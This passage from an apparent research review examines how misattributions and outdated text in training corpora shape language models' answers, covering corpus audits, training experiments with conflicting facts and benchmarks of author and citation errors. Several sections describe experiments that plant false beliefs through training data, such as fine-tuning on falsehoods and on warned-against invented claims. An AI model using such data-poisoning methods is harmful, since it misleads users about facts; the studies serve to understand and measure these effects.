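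They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 of Wikipedia's most edited pages, from April 2016 to April 2023. For each version, they measured the model's perplexity over the first 512 tokens. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so it is lower for text that the model predicts well. They dropped the highest and lowest 2.5% of values, averaged the rest for each month, and took the month with the lowest average as the effective cutoff. They also searched the training data for near-copies of the pages and matched each copy to the closest monthly version.

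Models trained on the Pile, an older corpus, had an effective cutoff of March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in the corpus. The RedPajama models' training data included a Wikipedia copy from 2023, but the models best predicted versions from around mid-2019. More than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in that data were from before 2023. Many came from Common Crawl, whose 2023 snapshots still contained versions from as early as 2016.

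Deduplication had missed many of these copies, some of which differed only in spacing or in the numbers of their citations. Another corpus, RefinedWeb, excluded everything from wikipedia.org, but Wikipedia's text still came in from other sites. A model trained only on RefinedWeb best predicted versions of that text from around January 2020. For those pages, the address in the corpus identifies whoever copied the text rather than Wikipedia.

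The best evidence that the copies caused the shift comes from Pythia, a family of models trained on the Pile. The Pile deliberately repeats its 2020 Wikipedia copy three times. Deduplicating the corpus removed the repeats, so older versions from Common Crawl made up more of the Wikipedia text. Models trained on the deduplicated corpus had an earlier effective cutoff. Deduplication also changed the rest of the corpus, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the repeats, but the cutoff moved in the direction the explanation predicts.

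Perplexity measures how probable a text is under a model, not what the model tells users, and Cheng and colleagues did not test whether the models gave outdated answers. But old copies could easily preserve a misattribution. Suppose a Wikipedia page credited a quotation to the wrong person until 2021, and 80% of the copies in the training data predate the correction. A model with no other source for the quotation would favour the wrong name, as with Plato, even though its developer could truthfully claim to have used the 2023 Wikipedia.

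Licence information in later corpora can also become outdated. Kandpal and colleagues collected the Common Pile in late 2024 and note that copyright owners may have changed their licences since then. Liu and Srikanth cite a 2026 study by Jeffrey Li and colleagues which found that the choice of extraction program changes both which pages get into a corpus and how models trained on it behave.

### The missing base rate

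No audit has measured what share of the author statements in a web corpus is wrong. Tests of extraction tools can't provide this figure, because they score a tool against the page's byline. If a page credits Santayana's line to Plato, a program that extracts "Plato" is scored as correct. The audits of phantom references came closer, but they covered the bibliographies of scholarly papers. Without that figure, no one can tell whether a model that gets 10% of attributions wrong is more or less accurate than the text it learned from.

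Researchers could estimate the rate from a sample:

1. Divide the corpus into groups, such as quotation sites, news, blogs and forums, and draw pages at random from each.
2. Mark every author statement on each page and choose one at random, giving it more weight if the page has many.
3. Have two people independently trace the text to its earliest source and classify the statement as right, wrong or unverifiable.
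4. Compare the original page with the extracted text, to separate mistakes on the page from those that extraction introduced.

If group $h$ contains a share $W_h$ of all author statements and a share $p_h$ of its sampled statements are wrong, the estimate for the corpus is

$$\hat{p} = \sum_h W_h\, p_h.$$

Suppose quotation sites contain 2% of the statements, and 30% of those are wrong, compared with 3% on other pages. The overall error rate is $0.02 \times 0.30 + 0.98 \times 0.03 \approx 0.035$. A simple random sample of 1,000 statements would include only about 20 from quotation sites, too few for a useful estimate of their error rate. The researchers should therefore sample these sites more heavily and correct for the oversampling with $W_h$.

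The work would be manageable. If about 5% of statements are wrong, a simple random sample needs

$$n \approx \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.05 \times 0.95}{0.01^2} \approx 1{,}825$$

statements to estimate the rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. At 20 minutes per statement, two checkers would need about 1,200 hours between them. Separate estimates for each group would take more.

Unverifiable statements would probably be a bigger problem than the sample size. If checkers find that 4% of statements are wrong and can't settle another 20%, the true error rate could be from 4% to 24%. The researchers should publish that range rather than drop the unsettled cases, because obscure texts are harder to check and may also be more likely to be misattributed.

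Audits would also need to report two error rates. One should count every copy of a statement, because each copy affects training. The other should count each distinct statement once, because a thousand copies may go back to one person's mistake. The pages that credit Plato with the line about war would each be an error in the first count, but together they would be one error in the second.

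## Training experiments: which of several conflicting versions a model learns

Suppose an audit found that 60% of the web pages naming a certain poem's author were wrong. To predict whether a model trained on those pages would name the wrong author, we would also need to know whether the wrong pages tended to name the same person.

### Scattered and copied errors

If 100 pages name the poem's author and 40 of them are correct, a model that reproduces the frequencies in its training text gives the correct name a probability of 40%. If the other 60 pages all name different people, each wrong name gets 1%, so the correct name is by far the most likely. If they all copied the same mistake, that wrong name gets 60% and becomes the most likely answer.

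More generally, let $c$ be the share of correct statements, and suppose the wrong ones are divided equally among $k$ names. The correct name leads if

$$c > \frac{1-c}{k}, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad c > \frac{1}{k+1}.$$

The correct name needs more than half of the statements if there is one wrong name, more than 20% if there are four, and more than 1.6% if there are sixty.

This matters most for a system that always outputs the most probable answer. Many chatbots instead pick at random according to the probabilities, so they would be wrong 60% of the time in both cases. But asking repeatedly would usually produce different wrong names if the errors are scattered, and the same wrong name if they are copied.

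By this arithmetic, the misprints that Simkin and Roychowdhury counted should do little harm. Copying spreads the correct reference as well as the misprints, and the correct reference was more than 50 times as common as the most common misprint, which appeared 78 times in about 4,300 citations (1.8%).

Copying can preserve an error much better if the error comes first. In Simkin and Roychowdhury's model, a share $R$ of citers take the details from the original and a share $M$ make a new mistake. If the very first citation is wrong, the expected share of wrong citations after $N$ citations is

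$$\frac{T}{N} = \frac{M}{x} + \left(1 - \frac{M}{x}\right)\frac{1}{N^{x}}, \qquad x = R + M - MR.$$

With $M = 0.01$, this gives:

| Citations so far | Wrong if 20% use the original | Wrong if 2% use the original |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 96% |
| 100 | 41% | 91% |
| 4,300 | 22% | 85% |

A paper's details are easy to check against the paper, so an early misprint stops being the most common version as citations accumulate. But few people who repeat a line about war look for it in Plato's dialogues or in a 1922 book of essays, so the right-hand column is probably closer to what happens with quotations, though nobody has measured $R$ for them.

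A phantom reference cites a work that does not exist, so it has no correct version to compete with. For example, nearly every document that attributes "The art of writing a scientific article" to anyone names Van der Geer, Hanraads and Lupton. Only a few pages contradict this by explaining that the article does not exist. The false attribution is therefore the most common answer, but a few hundred mentions in a huge corpus may be too few for the model to learn any answer.

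### Krestnikov's experiments with mathematics

Real models don't reproduce frequencies exactly, and they might favour correct statements for reasons other than frequency. Krestnikov (2026) tested this in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* by training models from scratch on mathematical problems. In the main experiment, each of 5,000 problems appeared twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one.

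In one version of the corpus, the wrong solutions contained random slips that resemble scattered errors, such as simplifying $6x + 15 - 4x$ to $2x + 11$ instead of $2x + 15$. In another, the wrong solutions followed one false rule for each type of problem, such as expanding $a(b+c)$ to $ab + c$, so their errors resemble copied ones.

Researchers often test such models by comparing the probability of the correct solution with that of a single wrong one. Krestnikov points out that this is misleading when the errors are scattered. Suppose a model gives the correct solution 50% and divides the other 50% among 12 possible slips. Each slip gets about 4%, so the correct solution wins every comparison, although the model is only reproducing the frequencies. Krestnikov therefore added up the probabilities of all the wrong solutions that the error generator could produce. If $C$ is the probability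 of the correct solution and $W$ is this total, the correct solution's share is

$$\frac{C}{C + W}.$$

A model that reproduces the frequencies scores exactly 50% on this measure, however many possible errors there are. A higher score means that it favours correct solutions. The average results were:

| Model size (parameters) | Random slips, all counted | Random slips, only one counted | One false rule |
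|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 65.5% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 76.0% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 80.3% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 77.6% | 48.8% |

Only the largest of these models favoured the correct solutions over random slips, by 9 points. Counting just one slip would have put the advantage at almost 28 points. A model of the same size scored 59.4% when trained on a second corpus, in which each problem appeared with either a correct or a wrong solution. Small models give some probability to wrong solutions that never appeared in training, which lowers their scores, so their low scores don't mean that they favoured errors.

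The models showed no preference for correct solutions over the false rule at any size. Their scores were slightly below 50% because the wrong solutions were a little shorter, and shorter texts tend to have a higher probability. When Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length, the scores rose to 46.7–49.3%. Larger models, with up to 3.08 billion parameters, scored similarly, at 54.5–56.8% against random slips and 49.3–50.7% against the false rule. The one exception was a false rule that changed only the first multiplication in a problem. Models favoured correct solutions over this rule, and Krestnikov has no explanation for it.

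Krestnikov also varied the proportions of correct and incorrect solutions. With four randomly wrong solutions for every correct one, a model that reproduced the frequencies would score 20%, but the 86-million-parameter models scored 36.1%. When the wrong solutions all used a single false rule, the smallest models followed the majority. They gave the wrong solution a higher probability in 72% of comparisons when 60% of the solutions used the rule, and in 90% of comparisons when 80% did. Because the rule produces only one wrong solution, it is fair to compare the correct solution with just that one.

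### The withdrawn explanation

Krestnikov originally argued that training favours whatever is easiest to compress. This would usually be the truth, because a correct rule summarises thousands of answers, whereas a model has to memorise random errors one by one. The paper's title refers to this explanation, but the latest version no longer claims to have established it.

Two experiments seemed to support this. When Krestnikov replaced the single false rule with two, choosing between them at random, the correct solution won 79% of the pairwise comparisons instead of 47%. But its share of the probability hardly changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%. In the other experiment, Krestnikov used false rules that took longer to describe. The correct solution's share rose from 55.6% to 71.8% when measured against one error, but fell from 55.6% to 51.3% when measured against all possible errors. In both experiments,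 the models divided their probability among more wrong solutions without giving more to the correct one.

Predictability seems to matter more. In a further test, the errors differed between problems, but a digit in each problem determined which error appeared. The correct solution's share fell to 43–45% in models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters. This may only mean that the models gave the correct solution a lower probability, though still a higher one than they gave the particular error in the corpus.

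Misattributions can be predictable in the same way. If websites tend to credit solemn lines about war to ancient philosophers, for example, a model could learn that tendency as well as the individual mistakes. The experiment used only arithmetic, so applying its result to misattributions is an analogy.

### Swapped names in Wikipedia

Krestnikov's test that most resembled an authorship error used 20,000 paragraphs from Wikipedia. A program replaced the names of people, places, organisations and other things. In one version, each replacement was a random name of the same type. In the other, the replacements were consistent, so that "France" always became "Japan". Krestnikov trained models on an equal mixture of original and altered text, then tested which version of 2,000 new paragraphs they assigned a higher probability.

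With consistent swaps, the models favoured the original in 45.9–48.7% of cases, so they showed no preference for the truth. With random swaps they favoured it in 69.5–71.5% of cases, but this figure can't be interpreted. A paragraph typically had eight names to replace, which allowed a huge number of false versions, each of them rare. A model that only reproduced how often each version appeared in its training data would have favoured the original almost every time.

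Some of the altered names probably belonged to authors, but a consistent swap doesn't simulate misattribution well, because it changes a name throughout the corpus and leaves few contradictions. When someone credits Santayana's line to Plato, everything else on the web about Plato stays the same. That other text could help a model detect that the line doesn't fit, but Krestnikov didn't test this.

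The results for mathematics probably exaggerate any advantage that a correct attribution would have. A model can learn how to multiply and so predict answers it hasn't seen, but no rule determines that Santayana wrote a particular line. Style and subject give only hints, and in this case they point to the wrong person. So the 9-point advantage may not exist for authorship, while the finding that models don't filter out a consistent error seems more likely to apply. Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models, which are far larger and learn from much more varied text.

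### Conflicting biographies

Invented biographies are a closer match for authorship, because nobody can work out an invented person's birthplace from other facts. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) gives this as one reason for using them. It also cites earlier work suggesting that fairly small models trained on such biographies store and use facts much as large ones do. This makes results from small models more relevant to authorship, but large models might still resolve conflicts differently.

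An early experiment of this kind varied the style of the text. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) invented 1,000 people and wrote two sets of five biographies for each, with different birth dates, birthplaces, universities, subjects and employers. One set might read like newspaper articles and the other like social media posts. The sets were the same size so that neither version was more frequent. After training the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on the biographies, they tested which version of each detail the model assigned a higher probability.

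The model favoured newspaper style over social media in 60.7% of cases and over novels in 63.9%. It favoured correct spelling over bad spelling in 59.5%. It showed almost no preference between newspapers and scientific reports (50.3%). The effect also varied between details, with the model favouring newspapers over novels in 80.1% of cases for birth dates but only 55.0% for employers. In Pythia models, the preference for newspapers over social media grew with model size.

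Li and colleagues suggest that models learn which kinds of text usually agree with the rest of the corpus. To test this, they invented two groups of newspapers and made one group agree with other documents more often. The trained model then also favoured that group's version of facts about other people.

These models date from around 2023, so the exact figures are mainly of historical interest. The experiment varied style and consistency, not authorship. If the result also applies to authorship, a model may be more likely to learn a wrong attribution from a museum or newspaper than a correction from a forum post. But both versions were equally common in the experiment, so it doesn't show how many forum posts it would take to outweigh one newspaper article.

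### How a model stores two versions

A model trained on two conflicting versions of a fact may learn both, even if it gives only one when asked. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, looked for traces of both versions. They invented 1,000 people with two biographies each, identical except for the person's university or employer, and another 1,000 people with only one biography. They trained four existing models, with 1 to 4 billion parameters, on all the biographies, and a second copy of each model on the same text without the conflicting biographies.

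A language model processes text in layers, and researchers can estimate what it would predict if it stopped at any given layer. In both copies of GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, certainty about the answer rose steadily until about layer 40. It then kept rising in the copy without conflicts but fell in the one with conflicts. The other three models showed a similar pattern in their final layers.

Pham and colleagues then tried to change the model's answers. For each person, they found the attention heads (components that move information between words) that contributed most to the version the model had not given. Amplifying those heads made the model switch to that version in 84–99% of cases. This suggests the model had stored both versions, but the evidence isn't conclusive because the researchers chose the heads for their effect on the answer they wanted. For real facts paired with an invented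 alternative, the same method succeeded in only 48–78% of cases.

Their sample sizes also imply that each model gave the second version for about half of the 1,000 people (486 to 503), as expected if frequency decides between two equally common versions. For any one person, small chance differences in wording or training order may have decided the answer.

The researchers found no single set of attention heads that settled conflicts for every person, though their search was fairly coarse. They think it more likely that separate parts of the network retrieve each version and the stronger signal determines the answer. If authorship works similarly, a model that attributes the line about war to Plato may also have stored Santayana's name, and a differently worded question could make the model give it. But the experiment varied universities and employers, and each version appeared only once,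 so it doesn't show what happens when wrong attributions outnumber correct ones a hundred to one.

### Repetition against established facts

The invented people were new to the models, whereas a model may have learned the right author before it is trained on a misattribution. Churina and colleagues took existing models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and trained them further on statements about 52 facts that the models might be expected to have learned already, such as what ice hockey players hit. Some statements gave the correct answer, "puck", and others gave a planted wrong answer, "ball".

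| Share of training statements that were false | Answers that gave the planted falsehood |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90–100% | more than 55% |

Typically another 25–35% of answers matched neither version. So when half of the statements were false, the planted answer was probably still no more common than the correct one. The models' existing knowledge may have given the correct answers an advantage, but the experiment didn't test this with facts that were new to them.

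Models often kept giving the correct answer for a long stretch of training, then switched within a short one. When all the statements were false, a shift became visible after about 1,000 of 12,000 training steps. Common, concrete facts were easier to overwrite than specialised ones. If the same applied to authors, fame would not protect an attribution from later errors. With only 52 facts, though, that pattern could easily depend on the choice of questions.

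Early in training, models could also give reasons for the planted answers. One model that had learned to give helium's atomic number as 4 justified it by saying that helium has four protons. This is some evidence of a model belief, because the model used the falsehood in further reasoning. Much later in training, such explanations became repetitive or irrelevant, but the models still gave the planted answers.

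That breakdown calls for caution because the training text contained only statements about these facts, whereas developers normally update models with much more varied text. Churina and colleagues attribute a large fall in common-sense reasoning to the false statements. But their 3-billion-parameter control model, trained only on true statements, lost 0.15–0.17 points on the same test (on a scale from 0 to 1) by late in training. Models of that size trained on falsehoods lost 0.12–0.16 on average, so the narrow training text may have caused much of the damage.

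The experiment varied the proportion of false statements about general knowledge. It suggests that many wrong attributions in an update could displace an author the model already knew, but it doesn't show how many would be needed among millions of ordinary pages. When 10% of the statements were false, the models seldom gave the planted answers, even in this narrow setting. That proportion is still far above the share of the most common misprint in the citation data.

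### Learning a claim from pages that deny it

Pages that correct a misattribution usually have to repeat it. An effect called negation neglect suggests that some of these pages could teach a model the mistake. The researchers who named the effect generated documents that presented six invented claims as true, including one that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. They then added warnings before and after the text that the story was entirely false, and trained models on these documents.

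To measure belief, they asked 50 questions about each claim in several formats and counted how often the answers treated it as true. The main results came from a version of Qwen3.5 with 397 billion parameters, much larger than the models in the other experiments:

| Training documents | Answers that treated the claim as true |
|---|---|
| None | 2.5% |
| Claim presented as true | 92.4% |
| The same, with warnings before and after | 88.6% |
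| The same, with warnings and the true facts | 39.9% |
| Claim denied within the sentence | 0% and 7% (two claims) |

When the researchers put the same documents in the prompt instead of training the model on them, it treated the claims as true in only 15.3% of answers, so it could interpret the warnings. In tests on a smaller model, labelling a claim in the training documents as fiction, or as having a 3% chance of being true, didn't help either.

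One explanation is that training leads a model to represent such a claim as true more readily than as false. The researchers tested this by adding examples in which the model denied a claim. The model learned to deny it and predicted the documents just as well. But when they removed the examples and continued training on the documents, the model soon began to treat the claim as true again.

The 7% in the table is for Brennan Holloway, an invented man repeatedly described in the documents as not being a dentist. When asked an open question, the trained model denied that he was one, but it sometimes filled in "dentist" when completing a sentence, so even a clear denial can create an association between two names or words.

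The format of a correction may therefore matter more than its conclusion for misattributions. A quotation site might print Santayana's line on its page about Plato, under the heading "Misattributed". This resembles the documents with separate warnings, and may be worse because extraction can remove the heading, as C4's rules would. The safest wording probably puts the denial and the right name in one sentence, such as "George Santayana, not Plato, wrote 'Only the dead have seen the end of war.'"

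Most debunking articles are probably less harmful than the documents in the experiment. Those documents told a false story in full and added warnings around it, while a typical debunking article discusses the mistake throughout and names the real author. The experiment also used a separate model for each claim, trained on many documents about it, whereas an ordinary corpus contains other pages that give the correct version. Models trained on novels don't generally report the plots as real events, so ordinary training must let them learn what is fictional.

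The experiment varied the position and wording of denials. Nobody has shown that a real debunking page caused a model to misattribute a quotation. Even so, anyone counting pages about Santayana's line should be careful about treating every correction as support for attributing it to him.

### An experiment on authorship

None of these experiments deliberately varied which author a text was credited to. Krestnikov's name swaps probably changed some authors by chance, and Li and colleagues used newspaper names as labels on other facts. Churina and colleagues don't list all 52 of their questions, so a few might concern authors, but they report no separate result for authorship. An experiment on misattribution would have to control how often each text appears with each name.

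A training experiment on conflicting versions should use invented texts, because, as *The Future of Facts* (2026) points out, it is hard to estimate how common a real fact is in a modern corpus, even with full access to the data. Researchers could write several thousand short sayings and assign each one an invented author. They would need to choose names of similar length and commonness and swap them between training runs so that no name had a built-in advantage.

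If half the pages credited a saying to Anna Veld and half to Tomas Rhee, both invented names, the model would have no basis for learning which one the researchers had chosen as the true author. The researchers would have to add supporting evidence for that author, such as a description of the book in which the saying first appeared. They could leave that evidence out for some sayings to measure how much it helped.

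The main conditions could be:

- Total mentions: 10, 100 or 1,000 per saying.
- Correct mentions: 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the total.
- Type of error: one wrong name copied every time, or a different wrong name each time.

If frequency alone matters, the model should learn copied errors instead of the correct version when only 20% or 40% of mentions are correct, but it should never learn scattered errors instead. Further conditions could test formal sources, namesakes and the different kinds of debunking page. The researchers should mix these pages into a large amount of ordinary text, because training on the sayings alone would repeat the main weakness of the experiment on established facts.

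They should then ask each model, in several wordings, who wrote the saying and whether a particular person wrote it, because a model might recognise the right author without naming them unprompted. Slocum and colleagues' tests of belief depth would show whether the model relied on the wrong author in other tasks. Web search should be off for all of these tests.

A control model, trained on the same corpus without the misattributions, would separate errors learned from the corpus from errors the model invents. Some of the misattributions should name a famous person, such as Plato. Suppose the control model credits 15% of those sayings to Plato because they sound like him, and the model trained on the misattributions credits 55% to him. The misattributions would then account for about 40 percentage points, and the remaining 15 would be guesses the model makes anyway.

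The experiment would need a fairly large number of sayings. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 50% and 60%, at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need about

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.4)}{0.1^2} \approx 384$$

sayings per condition. The 24 combinations of the main conditions would require about 9,200 sayings. At an average of 370 mentions each and 50 tokens per mention, they would take up about 170 million tokens, which is small compared with the billions of tokens in a typical training corpus. Training each model several times would cost more, but it would show how far the results depended on chance.

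## Tests of finished models: inherited errors and invented ones

Researchers testing a finished commercial model usually see only its answers, whereas in a training experiment they know which errors the text contains because they put them there. If a finished model names the wrong author, it may have learned the mistake from its training text, or it may have learned nothing about the author and guessed.

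### Wrong answers from error-free text

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model will get some birthdays wrong even if every statement about birthdays in its training text is true. Einstein's birthday appears thousands of times, but many people's birthdays appear only once, perhaps in an obituary. If these single mentions make up 20% of the birthday statements, the model should be wrong about at least roughly 20% of birthdays.

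The proof builds on Alan Turing's result that the share of items that appear exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the probability that the next item will be new. In this example, about a fifth of birthday questions would concern people whose birthdays were not in the text, if people come up in questions as often as they do in the text. No rule predicts a birthday, so a guess is wrong 364 times out of 365.

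Let $s$ be the share of statements that appear once and $N$ the number of statements. With a probability of at least 99%, the error rate satisfies

$$\text{err} \ge s - \frac{2}{364} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta,$$

where $\delta$ measures how far the model's probabilities are from matching the frequencies in the text. For $s = 0.2$, $N$ = 100 million and $\delta = 0$, the bound is $0.2 - 0.005 - 0.015 = 0.18$.

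A model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know" more often than that answer appears in the text, but its probabilities would then no longer match the text. The bound therefore applies to a base model, before developers train it further on good answers and ratings. Kalai and colleagues argue that models still often guess after this further training because most tests reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average.

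The author of an obscure text is hard to guess, much like a stranger's birthday. Subject and style give some clues, but there are far more possible names than dates. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation, they got three different titles with three different years, all wrong. It is much more likely that the chatbots guessed than that each copied a mistake from a different website. So when a model names the wrong author, that is not by itself evidence of an error in its training data.

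Kalai and colleagues assume error-free training text to show that models would still make errors. They expect higher error rates from real text, whose errors models can copy. They say further training reduces some copied errors, such as common misconceptions. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which presents an earlier version of the theory, suggests that models may also get references wrong because they lack the capacity to store so many facts.

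Studies of hallucination differ in which errors they count. *HalluLens* (2025) excludes anything that some part of the training data supports, so under its definition a model that had learned to credit Plato with the line about war would not be hallucinating. Kalai and colleagues count any plausible falsehood. Most tests of attribution compare the model's answers with an answer key, so their error figures combine inherited and invented errors.

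### Naming the authors of a paper

If models mostly guess when they have seen little about a text, they should make more mistakes about obscure papers than famous ones. Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming Up Authors*, tested this on 9,108 papers in eight fields, including medicine, physics and mathematics. They divided the papers into 13 groups by citation count, each with up to 100 papers per field. They gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each paper's title and year and asked them to name its authors without using web search.

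If an answer contains $M$ correct names and $H$ wrong ones, and leaves out $U$ of the true authors, its error is

$$\frac{H + U}{M + H + U}.$$

For example, if a paper has three authors and the model gives three names, one of which is right, the error is $4/5 = 0.8$.

For papers with at most two citations, the average error was above 0.98 for all three models. For those with more than 4,096 citations, it was 0.36 for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, and 0.17 for Claude. Zhong and colleagues drew their sample from 1.92 million papers, 37% of which had at most two citations. Weighting GPT-4o's results by the size of each citation group gives an error of about 0.97 for a randomly chosen paper, although people presumably ask more often about well-known ones.

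Much of this looks invented. For papers with one author, the models gave an average of 2.5 names, 2.3 of them wrong. They gave more names for single-author papers in medicine (3.1) than in mathematics (2.1), where papers typically have fewer authors. It is hard to see why websites would add more false co-authors in fields where papers usually have more authors, though they might well credit a paper to the wrong person.

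Zhong and colleagues also searched two open training corpora for each title together with the correct first author, and found almost no matches for papers with few citations. A page that gave the title with a wrong author would not have counted, so the result suggests that correct attributions were rare but does not rule out incorrect ones.

Their choice of papers also makes inherited errors harder to find. To get a reliable answer key, they kept only papers for which two databases agreed on the title and the first author's surname. This excluded papers that one database credited to the wrong first author, which are among the most likely to produce inherited errors. If both databases had the same mistake, a model that named the right author would lose points. The scoring also compared only surnames and first initials, so "Jun Wang" would count as a match for "Jing Wang".

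The prompt required a list of names and gave no option to decline. A chatbot that can say "I don't know" would presumably name fewer wrong authors, but Zhong and colleagues did not measure how many fewer.

### Recognising the right authors

A model may have stored the right authors even if it can't name them. Zhong and colleagues therefore gave GPT-4o four lists of authors for each paper and asked it to choose the right one. Guessing would be right 25% of the time, so they converted the share of correct choices, $a$, to $(a - 0.25)/0.75$, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect score.

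| Citations | Error when naming authors | Corrected score when choosing a list |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 0.99 | 79% |
| 33–64 | 0.96 | 95% |
| 257–512 | 0.87 | 99% |
| 1,025–2,048 | 0.73 | 98% |
| More than 4,096 | 0.36 | 100% |

They conclude that the model has usually stored the authors' names but fails to retrieve them. If so, the errors come neither from wrong training data nor from a complete lack of data.

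The three false lists contained random authors from the same field, so recognising one familiar name could be enough to choose correctly. Zhong and colleagues tried two harder versions of the test. In the first, each false list was the true list with one author replaced by a random researcher from the field, and the score for the least-cited papers hardly changed (78%). In the second, the replacement was a real collaborator of the first author, and the score fell to 53%, still far better than guessing.

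Even the harder versions may contain a clue to the answer. Suppose the true authors are A, B and C, and the false lists are X, B, C; A, Y, C; and A, B, Z. The true list overlaps most with the others, so a model could pick it without having stored anything about the paper. This clue disappears if every false list replaces the same author. Single-author papers also lack it, so separate results for them would better test what the model has stored.

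Zhong and colleagues also examined internal activity in two open models, Qwen3-32B and Mistral-Small-3.2-24B. Activity just before the answer predicted the logarithm of a paper's citation count fairly well ($R^2$ of about 0.6, against 0.13 for a prediction from the title alone). Developers might be able to use this signal to make a model decline questions about obscure papers. It would probably help less with inherited errors, because a widely copied misattribution could produce as strong a signal as a correct attribution.

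### Naming the author of a quotation

Models also do poorly at identifying the authors of quotations. Berman and colleagues built two sets of almost 8,000 quotations each and tested 11 models with extended reasoning off or at its minimum. The strongest models named the right author for about 25–27% of the quotations in one set and 21–23% in the other. At least six models scored below 10% on both. In the first set, GPT-5.1 named the right author for 26.7% of the quotations and nobody for about 13%, so it gave a wrong name for about 60%.

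When asked about the context of a quotation, GPT-5.1 often left out the author. It named no one for 47% of the quotations by white men and 64% of those by Black women, although Berman and colleagues had matched the groups for fame. When the prompt included the right author, the model left out the name only about 4% of the time.

The answer key came from a collection of 500,000 quotations, which probably contains many misattributions. Berman and colleagues checked 200 of the quotations they had selected and found that two named the wrong author, an error rate of 1% (95% confidence interval about 0.1% to 3.6%). Errors at this rate would barely affect the models' scores. But the researchers don't describe how they confirmed each author. If they relied on quotation sites that copy from each other, they could have missed the most widespread misattributions.

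They also removed every quotation that the collection listed under more than one author, so the benchmark leaves out many of the disputed quotations that would be most useful for studying inherited errors. For example, they would have dropped the line about war if the collection listed it under both Plato and Santayana. If the collection listed it only under Plato, they could have kept it, and a model that answered "Santayana" would have lost a point.

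For 3,188 of the quotations, Berman and colleagues counted Google results that contained both the full text and the listed author. The median was between 30 and 36 pages, depending on the group. With so few pages, models may well have often failed to learn the author and guessed. But as in the study of papers, the researchers did not count pages that named the wrong author, so the share of wrong answers inherited from the web is unknown.

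### Asking for references

Audits of published papers can find phantom references, but can't show which models produced them or how often. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, tested the models directly. They took 69 passages from biomedical papers, removed one reference from each, and asked the models to supply it, without web search. The 24,518 answers broke down as follows:

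| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| No such work found | 55.4% |
| Real work, with an identifier that leads to it | 30.9% |
| Real work, but no identifier that leads to it | 12.0% |
| Model declined | 1.7% |

The models ranged from small open ones to leading commercial ones, so the averages depend heavily on which models were included. Among the five models released in 2026, the share of non-existent works was 35.3%, and 31.8% of answers were correct in every detail. The newest model tested was from May 2026.

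Even when a model gave a real work with a valid identifier, it often got the authors wrong. The journal was right for 97.1% of these references and the year for 95.8%, but the author list for only 51.7%. The incorrect lists usually had the right first author and invented co-authors. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 supplied real works with valid identifiers about equally often (77.6% and 76.6%), but Opus got the authors right for 78.7% of them and Sonnet for only 28.7%.

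Citation habits may partly explain this. Many bibliographies shorten long author lists to the first name and "et al.", so training data would name first authors more often than later ones. Consistent with this, Zhong and colleagues found that when GPT-4o named at least one author correctly, it missed the first author 41.7% of the time and the tenth 70.5%. When a model fills in the missing names incorrectly, it introduces the error, because the shortened reference was correct but incomplete.

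Declining requests also lowers a model's overall rate of non-existent works. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest overall rate (10.2%), but it declined 52.1% of the requests. When it did answer, 21.3% of its references were to non-existent works.

Two other audits covered more references but separated these errors less clearly. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, collected 69,557 references from 10 models in four fields: structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GHOSTCITE*, collected 375,440 references from 13 models in 40 areas of computer science.

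| Audit | Lowest and highest error rate | Real work with the wrong authors |
|---|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues | 10.2% and 98.4% | Counted separately |
| Naser | 11.4% and 56.8% | Sometimes an error |
| Xu and colleagues | 14.2% and 94.9% | Not an error |

Naser scored each reference out of 100, with 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year, and classified anything below 80 as hallucinated. A reference with the exact title, the right year and entirely wrong authors could pass with 80. If the year was also wrong, it would score 60 and count as hallucinated, even though the work exists. Naser also had another model search the web for 75 of the references classified as hallucinated, and the search found that eight were real. Xu and colleagues compared only titles, so their figures don't measure errors in author names.

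All 10 models Naser tested did worse when prompted for recent works than for foundational ones. This fits the idea that models invent more when their training text contains little about a work.

Naser also found that when at least three models cited the same work, the reference was real 95.6% of the time. Independent guesses tend to differ, so agreement suggests that the models learned the reference from similar training text. The remaining 4.4% may include works missing from the databases, guesses so obvious that several models made them, and phantom references that the models had all learned. Naser did not separate these cases, but the 4.4% would be a good place to look for inherited errors.

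### Testing known mistakes

A more direct way to look for inherited errors is to start with a known mistake and see whether models repeat it. Topaz and colleagues did this with phantom references. In 50 of their 69 passages, the reference they had removed was a known phantom from a published paper. If models had learned these phantoms, they might have supplied them again, but they rarely did. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity between the new titles and the published ones was only 0.34, and 0.1% of the identifiers matched.

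This is the best evidence so far that models mostly invent phantom references rather than copy them from training data. But many of these phantoms probably appeared in only one paper, and some may have appeared after the models' training data ended. The models were also free to suggest any suitable work, so they could have learned a phantom reference without producing it in this test. Even a match would have been hard to interpret, because two models can invent the same title. The result therefore provides little evidence about older errors with hundreds of copies.

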